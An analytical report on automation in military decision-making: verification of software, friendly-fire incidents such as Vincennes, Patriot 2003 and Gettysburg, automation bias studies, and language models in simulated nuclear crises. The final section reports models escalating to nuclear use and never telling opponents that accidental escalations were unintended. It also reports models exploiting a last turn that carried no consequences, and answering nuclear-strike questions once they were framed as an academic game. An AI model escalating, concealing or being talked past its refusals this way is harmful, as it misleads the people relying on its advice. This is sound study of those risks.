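Formal verification replaces testing with mathematical proof. Engineers write down exactly what a program should do and prove that it does so for every possible input. By 1985 Parnas had seen proofs only for programs of well under 500 lines. In 2009 Klein and colleagues published a proof for seL4, an operating system core of 8,700 lines. The work took about 20 person-years, and the original proof assumed that the processor and the program that translates code into machine instructions worked correctly.

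A proof shows that a program matches its specification, but the specification may be wrong. This matters less for simple tasks. For example, engineers could specify NORAD's rule that an outgoing message must match the analysis behind it, then prove that a program follows that rule. Nobody can write an equally exact rule for which sensor readings mean that a nuclear attack has begun. Better tools, including AI that helps to write proofs, could reduce the labour of proving programs correct, but would not solve this problem.

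Researchers therefore usually prove narrower properties of neural networks. A common one is that small changes to an input x do not change its label:

for every x′ within a distance ε of x, score(no attack) > score(attack)

The software that checks this starts with a range of values for each part of the input. It calculates how far the values could spread at each layer of the network, then compares the ranges of the final scores. If the "attack" score can never be higher, the property holds. If the ranges are too wide to decide, the software splits the problem into smaller cases. In a common type of network, each unit can be on or off, so a network with 300 units could in the worst case require checking 2³⁰⁰ combinations.

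Katz and colleagues (2017) checked networks of that size from an experimental collision-avoidance system for drones. They proved several properties and found an input that violated another. Tools for such checks have since become much faster and can handle far larger networks. At a 2025 competition, eight teams tested their tools on 16 main sets of problems (Kaulen and colleagues, 2025). But these tools can be wrong. Zhou and colleagues (2024) built networks with hidden violations, and established tools sometimes "proved" that no violation existed.

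Such a proof covers only small changes around chosen inputs, so it would have been little help in 1983. The sunlight that caused the Soviet satellite's false alarm was probably a large change that nobody had chosen to examine.

A run-time monitor is a small program that checks a larger one while it is running and takes over if the larger one breaks a rule. Because the monitor is small, engineers may be able to prove that it works even when they can't prove anything useful about the program it checks. The F-16 fighter has a system of this kind that pulls the aircraft up if it is about to hit the ground and the pilot has not reacted.

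The F-16's monitor works because it can fall back on climbing, which is nearly always safer than flying into the ground. Missile warning has no such fallback, because suppressing an alarm is safe only if there is no attack, and passing it on is safe only if officers have time to question it. A monitor could still reject a physically impossible track, or hold back a missile count that does not match the sensor data. But it would need its own source of data, because a monitor that receives the same false readings will not detect the error.

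A safety case is a written argument that combines the different kinds of evidence. It starts with a claim, for instance that a program will falsely report an attack less than once in ten years, and divides it into smaller claims about the classifier, the message checks, the monitor and so on. Engineers attach evidence to each claim and state their assumptions. This makes weak points easier to find and shows how doubts add up. If the argument needs five claims to be true and engineers are 99% sure of each, they can be only about 95% sure of the whole argument, and that figure doesn't account for any claim they forgot to include.

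A safety case depends on the judgement of the people who write and check it. In September 2006 a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the aircraft's safety case, completed in 2005, had missed the serious fire hazard that probably caused the loss. Many of those involved had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for more than 30 years, and they treated the safety case as paperwork. A safety case for Golden Dome would need independent reviewers who did not assume the system was safe, but the Pentagon has cut the staff of its independent test office by half.

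## Automated air defence and the people who supervise it

Air defence provides the longest record of people supervising machine judgement under time pressure. Since the 1980s, many crews who defend ships and bases have worked with computers that track objects, suggest what they are and can fire without waiting for an order. The crews often have a minute or less to disagree with the computer. Air defence crews have dealt with thousands of real missiles and drones, whereas no nuclear warning system has ever had to recognise a real nuclear attack.

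### From radar echo to missile launch

A radar produces a stream of separate echoes, and tracking software has to work out which ones come from the same object. It predicts where each known object should be at the next look, finds the echo that fits best and corrects its estimate:

new position = predicted position + K × (measured position − predicted position)

K is the weight, between 0 and 1, that the software gives the new measurement. If two aircraft cross, or one disappears for a few seconds, the software can attach an echo to the wrong track. One aircraft then appears on the screen with another's history.

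An identification friend or foe (IFF) system sends a coded radio signal, and a friendly aircraft's transponder replies with the right code. The system can confirm that an aircraft is friendly but not that it is hostile, because an aircraft that doesn't reply may be a friend with a broken transponder.

The computer then ranks the tracks, partly by how soon each could arrive. An aircraft 40 km away approaching at 250 metres per second could arrive in 160 seconds. A missile 20 km away approaching at 800 metres per second could arrive in 25 seconds, so it goes to the top of the list.

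Crews can usually choose how much of the rest to leave to the machine. In manual mode they select the target and fire. In a supervised mode the computer starts the engagement and a person can stop it. In automatic mode it fires at whatever meets conditions the crew set earlier, and they may have no time to intervene. White (2026), of the US Army War College, says a person in this position decides only the conditions under which the machine will act, and no longer whether to act. His examples are Aegis (the combat system on American cruisers and destroyers), Phalanx (a gun that serves as a ship's last line of defence) and Israel's Iron Dome.

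Manual mode is less manual than it sounds, because the crew still rely on tracks and labels that software has produced.

### USS Vincennes, July 1988

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship, which carried Aegis, was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time. A Navy investigation led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty (1988) compared the crew's memories with the data Aegis had recorded.

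The airliner took off from Bandar Abbas at 10.17 a.m. Iranian time, and Vincennes detected it almost at once. Its transponder sent the correct civilian code, but an operator also read a military code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. He had apparently left his IFF equipment set to the airport's distance as the airliner flew away, and so picked up a military aircraft on the ground. Several people in the control room now believed they were tracking an F-14. An operator checked a list of airline flights but missed this one, which had left 27 minutes late.

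The ship broadcast warnings, mostly on a military frequency that the airliner could not receive. Captain Will Rogers decided to fire about 3 minutes and 40 seconds after first hearing that the aircraft might be a threat. During that time his officers told him that it was descending and speeding up, but Aegis had recorded it climbing steadily at about 380 knots. The ship's missiles destroyed it at 13,500 feet, less than eight minutes after take-off.

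Fogarty concluded that Aegis had worked as designed and that the crew, under stress, had unconsciously distorted the data to fit what they expected. The displays made this easier because an operator had to compare altitude readings from different moments to tell whether an aircraft was climbing, and the large screens in front of the captain did not show altitude. The captain of USS Sides, a nearby frigate, was tracking the same aircraft and judged it no threat.

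Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, recommended adding altitude to the large screens. The Navy also started a research programme on how teams make decisions under stress. Iran's government maintained that the Americans had attacked the airliner deliberately. A mistake of this kind can therefore worsen a crisis even if investigators later explain it well.

### The Patriot losses of 2003

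The US Army's Patriot system uses ground radars and interceptors against aircraft and ballistic missiles. During the Iraq war, on the night of 22–23 March 2003, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado bomber that was returning to base, killing both crew members. The first error came from the software, which had classified the descending aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars.

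Britain's Ministry of Defence (2004) found that the Patriot software that classified an RAF Tornado as an anti-radiation missile in 2003 used criteria that were too broad and did not reflect the threat from Iraq. The Tornado did not respond to the battery's IFF (identification friend or foe) signal, most likely because its transponder had lost power. The battery had also not loaded one set of IFF codes. Its crew had about a minute to decide, believed a missile was heading for them and fired in self-defence. The investigators thought that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

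On 24 March a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, and the pilot fired a missile that damaged the radar. On 2 April Patriot interceptors shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Nathan White. The system had mistaken the aircraft for a ballistic missile. In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre explains that units were keeping their launchers on standby after the loss of the Tornado. When the false missile track appeared, an officer ordered the launchers to "ready" as preparation, believing that a person would still have to make the final decision to fire. But the firing software was in automatic mode, so the launchers fired as soon as they were ready.

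The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in the war. The system had engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it covered, with eight confirmed successes and one probable. The panel found that the system operated largely automatically and that the Army had trained crews to trust the software. This made sense for a heavy missile attack, but coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the war.

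Given those numbers, silence is a poor reason to fire. Suppose that on 1% of the sorties an aircraft had come near a battery and failed to answer its IFF query. There would have been 410 silent friendly aircraft and nine silent missiles, so only about 2% of silent objects would have been missiles. Nearly all the remaining evidence would have to come from the object's speed and path, and in the Tornado's case the software's rules for judging that evidence were faulty.

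The panel recommended giving operators more control, which meant changing the software, displays and training. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who studied the losses, argued in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that automation does not reduce the need for expertise. Supervisors have to know the job well enough to recognise when the machine is wrong, and watching a machine that is usually right gives them little practice.

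### USS Gettysburg, December 2024

In the early hours of 22 December 2024, USS Gettysburg, an Aegis cruiser of the same class as Vincennes, shot down an American F/A-18 that was about to land on the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) and TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reconstruct the night from the Navy's 152-page investigation, which uses Greenwich time.

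American aircraft took off at about 5 p.m. to attack Houthi targets in Yemen. The Link 16 network, which ships and aircraft use to share positions, was down from about 6 p.m. until just after 9 p.m. The Houthis responded sooner than expected with drones and cruise missiles, and commanders assigned some of the returning jets to shoot these down. The change surprised the captain of the cruiser Gettysburg, who called his superiors to object. The cruiser had to limit its radar coverage while its helicopter landed, and the radar aircraft overhead was having trouble with its radar.

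By about 11.25 p.m., people on the cruiser believed that all friendly aircraft had landed. Their system had tagged two approaching jets as "unknown", and the crew took them for anti-ship cruise missiles. The cruiser fired at one jet, whose two crew members ejected just before the missile hit. About a minute later it fired at the other, but that missile burned out and passed one or two plane-lengths behind the aircraft. The cruiser's crew had also targeted a third jet but did not fire.

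The strike group's lawyer was the first on the carrier to notice something was wrong, because a supposed missile was showing up as a friendly track. Then someone said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The officer in charge of the watch did not order a cease-fire for almost five minutes. He had the power to stop an engagement, but the second missile left the ship within about a minute of the first.

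The IFF equipment had been failing intermittently for weeks. It sometimes showed old replies or did not match a reply to the right track. TWZ reports that the people on duty did not know it was faulty that night. An "unknown" label therefore looked like evidence against the jets, when it meant that the ship had lost its means of recognising them. A warning on the display that IFF was unreliable might have helped more than a better classifier.

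The investigators held the captain responsible and said his decision was neither "reasonable" nor "prudent", according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps*. The Navy relieved him in January 2025. The investigators also found that the cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier group whose air defence it was meant to run. U.S. Fleet Forces Command lists this lack of joint training among the causes, as well as the absence of "forceful backup", meaning people willing to challenge a decision.

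The Navy has since spent more than $55 million to address faults in the Aegis software and begun 15 training initiatives. A senior officer told reporters that the IFF problem affected ships across the fleet, not just the cruiser. A second Aegis ship that night would therefore have been a weaker check than it might seem. The Navy has redacted many of the report's conclusions, so outsiders can't easily judge whether the changes address the causes.

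### Friendly fire in the war with Iran

On 2 March 2026, the third day of the war with Iran, three American F-15E fighters were shot down over Kuwait, and all six crew members survived. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributed the losses to Kuwaiti air defences and announced an investigation. As of October, the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026) listed the losses as friendly fire but gave no cause for it.

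Unofficial accounts conflict over what shot down the F-15s. New Lines Magazine's *A friendly fire incident in Kuwait points to the peril of AI* said a Kuwaiti Patriot battery was generally suspected. But Israel National News' *American F-15s were shot down due to mistaken identification*, citing the Wall Street Journal, says a Kuwaiti F/A-18 fired three missiles after the F-15s appeared on local radar. Valduga (2026), in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo*, adds that experts who analysed images also thought an F/A-18 had hit at least one of the jets. If an F/A-18 was responsible, a pilot fired the missiles and software may have contributed a bad track or nothing at all, so it would be premature to count the losses as a failure of AI.

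Less than a day earlier, radar had missed a deadly drone strike on the American command post in Kuwait. People who have just seen an attack get through have reason to fire sooner at the next doubtful object, though there is no public evidence that this happened.

An American fighter may have shot down a US F-16 off Oman on 4 December, according to people familiar with the initial review cited in *Friendly Fire Believed Responsible for Downed F-16 Near Iran* (Gordon, 2026). Iran's military denied responsibility, and the official investigation was still open the next day.

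### Successful defences and the missing rate

These cases are well known because they went wrong. The Houthis had tried to attack the US Navy more than 200 times by the night of the Gettysburg incident, and no Houthi weapon is known to have hit an American warship in that campaign. In January 2024 the destroyer USS Gravely used its Phalanx gun to shoot down a cruise missile about a mile away. At a typical speed for such a missile, it would have reached the ship in about six seconds.

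Holding fire can also be fatal. Fourteen months before the Vincennes incident, an Iraqi aircraft fired two missiles at the frigate USS Stark in the Gulf and killed 37 sailors. The crew had not considered the aircraft hostile and had left the ship's Phalanx on standby.

Air defences can both succeed and fail during the same attack. In February 1991 the British destroyer HMS Gloucester shot down an Iraqi missile that threatened the battleship USS Missouri. During the same attack, a Phalanx gun in automatic mode on another American ship fired at a cloud of metal strips that Missouri had released as a decoy, and some of the rounds hit Missouri.

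A failure rate depends heavily on the denominator. In 2003 Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft in about 41,000 sorties, or roughly one in 20,000. But if all nine of its engagements against missiles succeeded, those two aircraft were 18% of everything it shot down. The rate per sortie is the better estimate of a pilot's risk, although many flights never came near a battery. The 18% is closer to what an officer needs to know when the system recommends firing.

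Nine successes in nine attempts are also too few to establish high reliability. By the method used earlier for missile tests, they are compatible with a failure rate of up to 28%. The Red Sea campaign produced a much larger sample, but mostly of drones and relatively simple missiles, so its results can't be assumed to hold against a rival with better weapons and electronic deception.

### Experiments on automation bias

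The Patriot crews believed incorrect software output, but the crew of Vincennes overlooked correct data, so telling people to trust machines less would not be enough. Psychologists have tried to measure how people weigh a machine's advice against their own evidence. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave 80 students a simple flight simulation with gauges to monitor. Half of them also had an automated aid that pointed out problems. When the aid failed to report an event, students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though their gauges showed it was wrong.

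Holbrook and colleagues (2024) studied a task closer to targeting. More than 500 people saw a rapid series of images, each for less than a second, marked with enemy or civilian symbols. They then had to classify one of the images as enemy or civilian and decide whether to attack. Before they confirmed their choice, a robot gave them random advice. People reversed their decision in most of the cases where the advice contradicted them, and their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%. The study did not compare short and long viewing times, so it does not isolate the effect of time pressure.

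Time pressure can also make it reasonable to defer. Suppose a hurried person is right 70% of the time and a machine 95% of the time, on a question with two possible answers, and that their errors are independent. When they disagree, the chance that the machine is right is

(0.95 × 0.30) ÷ (0.95 × 0.30 + 0.05 × 0.70) ≈ 89%

If the machine is right only half the time, as in Holbrook's experiment, the figure is 30%. The person should follow the first machine and ignore the second, but someone who doesn't know how reliable each machine is cannot tell the two apart. The 95% might also come from tests that did not resemble the actual attack.

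The more reliable a machine is, the harder its remaining errors can be to catch. Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) had people match friendly units to enemy targets with aids that were right 60% or 80% of the time. When the aid recommended a decision, its mistakes harmed performance more if it was the 80% aid. Mistakes did less harm when the aid only organised the information and left the choice to the person.

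Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024) is the largest study of automation bias in a national-security setting. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to identify aircraft, and recorded whether participants changed their answers after some received advice from a human analyst and others from an AI system. People with the least knowledge of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge were most inclined to over-rely on it, and this tendency levelled off among people who knew more.

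A short introductory course could therefore make officers trust the system more without teaching them when it fails. The study does not prove this, because Horowitz and Kahn measured what participants already knew and did not train them. The participants were also members of the public who were under no threat and had not practised for the job, so the experiments are better evidence that automation bias exists than of how often it would affect a trained crew.

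### The Air Force's DASH trials

The US Air Force has run a series of trials called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming) to test whether software can help officers plan air battles. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) quotes the colonel in charge of the first trial as saying that machine support could "dramatically reduce decision time" and improve decisions. Shephard Media's *US Air Force DASH 2 experiment compares AI and human judgement* reports that in the second trial machines made recommendations in under ten seconds and produced 30 times more options than human-only teams.

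Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, said machine recommendations in the third trial were "up to 90 percent faster" than traditional methods (Breaking Defense, 2026). The best machine solutions showed "97 percent viability and tactical validity". People took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their options were judged viable and valid. If "90 percent faster" means a tenth of the time, the fastest machines needed about two minutes. Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *Human machine teaming in battle management* describes a similar gain, from minutes or tens of minutes to tens of seconds.

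These numbers concern courses of action, such as which aircraft to send against which target, so they do not show that AI judges threats twice as well as people. A plan can count as tactically valid even if the target is a misidentified airliner. The published statements also omit how many plans the judges assessed and whether they knew which came from machines.

The comparison probably overstates the machines' performance, because it matches the best of them against people in general. If five programs each produce valid plans 90% of the time and each submits 30 plans, there is a 64% chance that at least one of them will get 29 (97%) or more right by luck alone. A fair test would choose the best program in one trial and measure it in another.

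Ohlund said his team saw no hallucinations, or invented facts, during the experiment. Breaking Defense contrasts this with other recent Air Force tests in which planning algorithms made subtle errors. Such errors matter more when a machine produces many options. If a human team would write three plans and a machine offers 30 times as many, an officer who spends 20 seconds on each needs half an hour to read them all, which is longer than the roughly 17 minutes the fastest machines saved.

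An opinion article in The Cipher Brief argues that a reviewer can catch more than obvious errors only by redoing the machine's work, which gives up most of its speed. A reviewer who merely signs off adds delay but little safety. In such cases, the article recommends slowing the system or narrowing its task until a person can properly check it, or admitting that the machine has made the decision and designing controls for that.

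Plans would be easier to review if the software flagged the assumption each one most depended on, such as one about a track with no IFF reply. The reported DASH figures don't include how often officers caught a bad plan, which would be the most useful number for judging their supervision.

### Whether a five-second delay would help

American policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force but sets no minimum time for that judgment. *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, a paper by the policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes that at least five seconds should pass between a machine's recommendation to kill and the attack. Commanders could waive the rule, and it would not apply to systems that shoot down incoming munitions.

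The figure comes mainly from research on drivers who take back control of automated cars. According to the group, drivers understand very little of the situation in under about three seconds and gain useful understanding up to about seven. The group also cites combat studies in which ten-second delays in position updates made identification markedly worse. This is reasonable evidence that one or two seconds is too short, but weaker evidence that five is enough, because a driver can look at the road, while an air-defence officer sees symbols that may be wrong.

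Five seconds is enough to read a label and notice a missing IFF reply, but verifying a track usually takes longer. Flight 655 climbed at an average of about 30 feet per second, so its altitude would have changed by only about 150 feet in five seconds. An officer would have needed perhaps half a minute of readings to see an unmistakable climb of 900 feet. Calling another ship to ask what its radar showed could take just as long.

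Americans for Responsible Innovation uses the Tornado as an example and says the Patriot operator had less than ten seconds from detection to impact, but the British investigation found that the crew had about a minute to decide. Rogers had 3 minutes and 40 seconds. Both crews already had more than the proposed minimum, but they lacked a reason to doubt the identification or a quick way to test it.

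The exemption for incoming munitions creates a larger problem, because it depends on the same classification that the delay is supposed to let people check. The crews or their software took the Tornado for an anti-radiation missile, the F/A-18 over Iraq for a ballistic missile and the F/A-18 over the Red Sea for a cruise missile, so a rule with this exemption would not have applied to any of the three engagements. It might have applied to the Vincennes, whose crew thought they were facing an aircraft, but they already took much longer than five seconds before firing.

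A simple calculation shows why dropping the exemption would be dangerous. A ship's radar can detect a sea-skimming missile only once it comes over the horizon, about 28 km away. Suppose interceptors average 800 metres per second and cannot hit anything closer than 3 km, and the crew need three seconds to see whether a shot has worked. The table shows how long the crew can wait before firing and still have time for a second shot.

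| Threat | Detection to impact | Longest wait that leaves two shots | Distance covered in five seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise missile at 280 m/s, seen at 28 km | 100 seconds | 76 seconds | 1.4 km |
| Cruise missile at 800 m/s, seen at 28 km | 35 seconds | 14 seconds | 4 km |
| Cruise missile at 280 m/s, already within 1.6 km | 6 seconds | None | 1.4 km |
| Rocket-propelled grenade at 250 m/s, fired from 100 m | 0.4 seconds | None | It has already hit |

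A crew that needs ten seconds to establish a track and prepare a shot has time for two shots at the faster missile. If the crew took five seconds longer, it would have time for only one, and the chance of the missile getting through would rise from 4% to 20%, assuming each interceptor works 80% of the time and failures are independent. Against the slower missile, the crew could wait more than a minute and still have time for both shots.

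A fixed delay is therefore too short to verify many tracks and too long for some real missiles. Software could instead show the crew how many seconds they can safely wait and list the checks that fit into that time. In the first row of the table, they could call the carrier and watch for the track to change course. In the second row, they could repeat the IFF query and check that the equipment was working. The crew would often have time to find out that a jet on its way to land was not a missile. The countdown would depend on the software's estimate of speed and range, but radar measures these more reliably than it identifies objects.

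In the last two rows of the table, the decision has to come before the attack. White recommends that commanders demand near-certainty from a machine in an ambiguous crisis and accept a lower confidence score once heavy fighting has begun. One reason for such caution in a crisis is that shooting down a Chinese or Russian aircraft could start the war that the ship was there to prevent. But a crew that demands near-certainty is also more likely to be hit before it fires, as USS Stark was. A program's confidence score can also be high when the program is usually wrong, as happened with the Air Force's experimental target-recognition program.

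## Language models in simulated nuclear crises

A language model could influence a nuclear decision without controlling any weapon. Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, says in Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) that "no one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos", but that models already advise strategists.

A model that condenses hundreds of reports into one page has to leave most of them out. If it drops the line saying that a rival announced a missile test last week, the leader reads about an unexplained launch. A model's forecast that an opponent is about to strike can also make firing first look like self-defence, even though the forecast adds no new evidence. NSI's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) describes an Arctic wargame in which AI played the adversary against people. The model's moves put real pressure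 on the players, but off-the-shelf models tended to make a state look more rational than it might be and could understate the role of its leaders' psychology. A forecast from such a model might miss that an opponent is frightened or misinformed.

A model can also rank options. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* argues that AI is more useful for mapping possible routes to escalation than for predicting which one a crisis will take, and that it could examine millions of scenarios. Officers can read only a few, so the software that ranks them would largely determine which ones leaders consider. Automation bias makes people less likely to ask what the software left out.

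By 2024, researchers were testing language models as decision-makers in simulated crises. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera and colleagues had models run invented countries, and most of the models escalated, often suddenly. Shrivastava and colleagues found that rewording a prompt, or just running it again, changed models' decisions in a military crisis. Newer studies test later models, record each model's predictions before it acts, and repeat the same question many times.

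### Payne's 21 games

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The two invented countries loosely resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One had better technology and more warheads, and the other had a larger army.

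On each turn, each model assessed the situation, its own abilities and its opponent's honesty, then forecast the opponent's next action. It then chose a public signal and an action, which did not have to match, without seeing the opponent's choice. Payne could therefore compare what a model expected, what it announced and what it did.

The models chose from a ladder of 30 options, adapted from the Cold War strategist Herman Kahn. They saw a description of each option but not the value Payne had given it, which ranged from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. All-out conventional war had a value of 100, and the first tactical (battlefield) nuclear strike had a value of 450. The side that chose the higher option generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. When a model chose a nuclear-level option, the program had a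 5% to 15% chance of raising it by one to three steps. Only the model whose choice was raised learned that the escalation was accidental.

The table shows how often each model reached four levels. Each percentage is a share of 14, because a game against itself counts twice.

| Level reached | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling (125 or more) | 100% | 100% | 93% |
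| Tactical nuclear use (450 or more) | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat of strategic strikes (850 or more) | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Strategic nuclear war (1,000) | 0% | 7% | 14% |

At least one side reached the level of tactical use in 95% of games. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure* gives the same percentage for nuclear threats, but that figure is for games in which both sides signalled with nuclear weapons. At least one side did so in every game.

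The figure for tactical use may include games in which a model only threatened to use nuclear weapons, because two of the options above 450 are threats against cities. Payne notes three cases in which such a threat came before any nuclear use. If those were three separate games and no nuclear weapons were used later in them, the share of games with actual use would be 81%.

The figure also counts whole games, in each of which the models had many chances to escalate. Of about 650 choices in all, 28 were at 450 or more and came before a game's last turn. At most 42 others could have come on last turns, so between 4% and 11% of choices were at 450 or more. An average game had about 31 choices. If choices were independent, a rate of 9% would produce at least one choice at that level in about 95% of games.

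Strategic nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and the other two times GPT-5.2 chose lower options that the accident rule raised to 1,000. The forum post *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* objects that Payne describes GPT-5.2 as "willing to reach 1000" in one passage. It also points out that both of GPT-5.2's games ended at once, so the model could not respond to the accident. Payne does state elsewhere in the paper that GPT-5.2 never chose this level deliberately.

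No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. The rules favoured whichever side escalated further, so a concession usually meant losing ground, though Payne calls the result "somewhat alarming". It is more worrying that in the 18 games with accidents, no model told its opponent that an escalation had been unintended, although the prompts invited it to consider doing so. Opponents treated the accidents as deliberate.

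Nuclear escalation rarely made an opponent back down. In *Shall we play a game?* (2026), Payne writes that opponents de-escalated 25% of the time after tactical nuclear use, but in the full paper that figure covers all nuclear-level actions, including mere signals. After tactical use or anything higher, opponents de-escalated 18% of the time by one count and 14% by another.

Claude's forecasts were within 50 points of the opponent's actual choice 66% of the time, GPT-5.2's 59% and Gemini's 51%. This margin makes the forecasts look more accurate than they were, because all 11 conventional options lie between 3 and 100. A model that predicted border incursions (50) was within the margin even if its opponent began an all-out conventional war (100). Some of the worst errors came when an opponent changed its behaviour. In one game Gemini predicted a conventional mobilisation because GPT-5.2 had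 held back until then, but GPT-5.2 chose multiple nuclear strikes on that turn.

### Whether the deadline changed behaviour

In nine games, the models were told only that play would stop after 40 turns. In the other 12, the scenario set a deadline of 12, 15 or 20 turns, and the side that held more territory at that point won.

| Model | Average action, open-ended | Average action, deadline | Wins, open-ended | Wins, deadline |
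|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 187 | 198 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 183 | 180 | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 78 | 200 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |

Only GPT-5.2 clearly changed its behaviour under a deadline, reaching the level of tactical nuclear use in one of its five open-ended games and in all eight of its deadline games. If it were equally likely to reach that level in both kinds of game, a difference this large would arise less than 1% of the time. Claude won less often under a deadline but chose almost the same level of action on average. Three of its four defeats were against GPT-5.2.

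The deadline may not be the cause, because the games with deadlines also used different stories. The open-ended scenarios were about alliances and shifts in power. In one deadline scenario, First Strike, the prompt said the enemy might launch within hours and that success "requires decisive nuclear action". In another, the enemy planned to overthrow the government. Payne acknowledges he can't fully separate the deadline from the rest of the scenario. He still thinks the deadline is the better explanation, because each model behaved consistently across scenarios.

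Some of his own results suggest that the deadline was not always the cause. Two of the three strategic nuclear wars happened in First Strike, on turns 4 and 5 of a possible 15. The deadline was at least ten turns away, so the instruction to strike first seems a more likely cause.

Better evidence for Payne comes from a scenario about mining rights, in which nobody's survival was at stake. On the last turn of one game, GPT-5.2 was behind on territory. It wrote that "there is no future turn to recover", used a tactical nuclear weapon and won. But its opponent could not retaliate after the last turn, whereas a real leader who fires just before a deadline still faces the consequences. The model may have been responding more to the lack of consequences than to urgency. Researchers could test this by running the scenario with and without the deadline, and letting some games continue after it.

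### The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark

Payne's games are detailed, but there are few of them. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked models much simpler questions and collected about 380,000 answers. Experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation and 25 each about arms control, acquiring nuclear weapons, and stopping other states from acquiring them. In one escalation scenario, conventional strikes have destroyed half of a country's nuclear arsenal, and the model has to recommend no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use.

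Jensen and colleagues turned the 151 scenarios into 9,514 prompts by varying which country made the decision and adding sentences to some prompts. Four Chinese models (DeepSeek, ERNIE, GLM and Qwen) and four American models (Claude, Gemini, GPT and Llama) each answered every prompt five times, with the options in random order. No answer counted as correct. The main measure of escalation was how often a model chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use.

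This rate ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, and most of these answers were threats. Every model chose nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers, and Claude never did. Gemini was the most likely to recommend nuclear use, at 1.9%, but also the most likely to recommend no escalation, at 58%. Models that seemed restrained on one subject were not always restrained on another. For example, Claude was among the least forceful in a crisis, but it declined to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the other seven models.

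The country a model advised affected its choices more than the sentences added to the prompt. On average, models chose a nuclear option 31% of the time when they advised North Korea and 10% when they advised the United States. Jensen and colleagues don't call this bias, because countries have different nuclear doctrines and the best advice may differ too. One set of added sentences described a threat to the country's survival and said that some people favoured a strategic nuclear strike. These sentences raised the rate of nuclear choices by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek, 4.2 for GPT and 4.1 for GLM, but had no statistically significant effect on the other five models.

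Both studies tested GPT-5.2. In the benchmark, mentioning national survival and a nuclear strike raised its rate by only about four points, far less than the change in Payne's deadline games. This suggests that alarming language alone did not cause the change in Payne's games, though a single question is a very different test from a long game.

The language of the prompt can also affect what a model recommends. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) gave nine models the same history of nine escalating rounds and asked only for the tenth move. Jensen and colleagues report that some of the models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English. Several models also refused to answer a direct question about nuclear use, but all nine answered when Touchent presented it as a move in an academic game.

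### What simulated crises can establish

In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) argue that games between models provide evidence about models but little about how people would behave. They also suggest that models escalate because of their training data. The classic books on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve, and governments exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons. Officials express their doubts in private, so those doubts don't become training data. This explanation is plausible, but Panda and Reddie present it as untested.

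Payne's position is closer to theirs than the headlines suggest. He writes that simulations can help strategists only if researchers first work out where models reason like people and where they don't. In response to the charge that his Cold War setting primed the models to escalate, he notes that each model played both countries and that the three behaved very differently with the same prompts. This shows that the prompts did not determine every choice, but the prompts and rules could still have made all three models more aggressive.

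In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) had AI players manage a border crisis between two nuclear-armed countries. The players staged nuclear demonstrations but avoided war, which surprised League and Dawson given the earlier studies. The rate of nuclear use in one game therefore cannot be used to estimate how often models would recommend it in general.

Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues had people complete the same tasks. People might also use nuclear weapons freely in Payne's game, where escalation gains territory and nobody dies. Jensen and colleagues review an earlier US–China wargame, without nuclear options, in which models could be more aggressive than national-security experts. Jensen and colleagues explain that because experts disagree sharply, a useful comparison would need a large and varied group of them.

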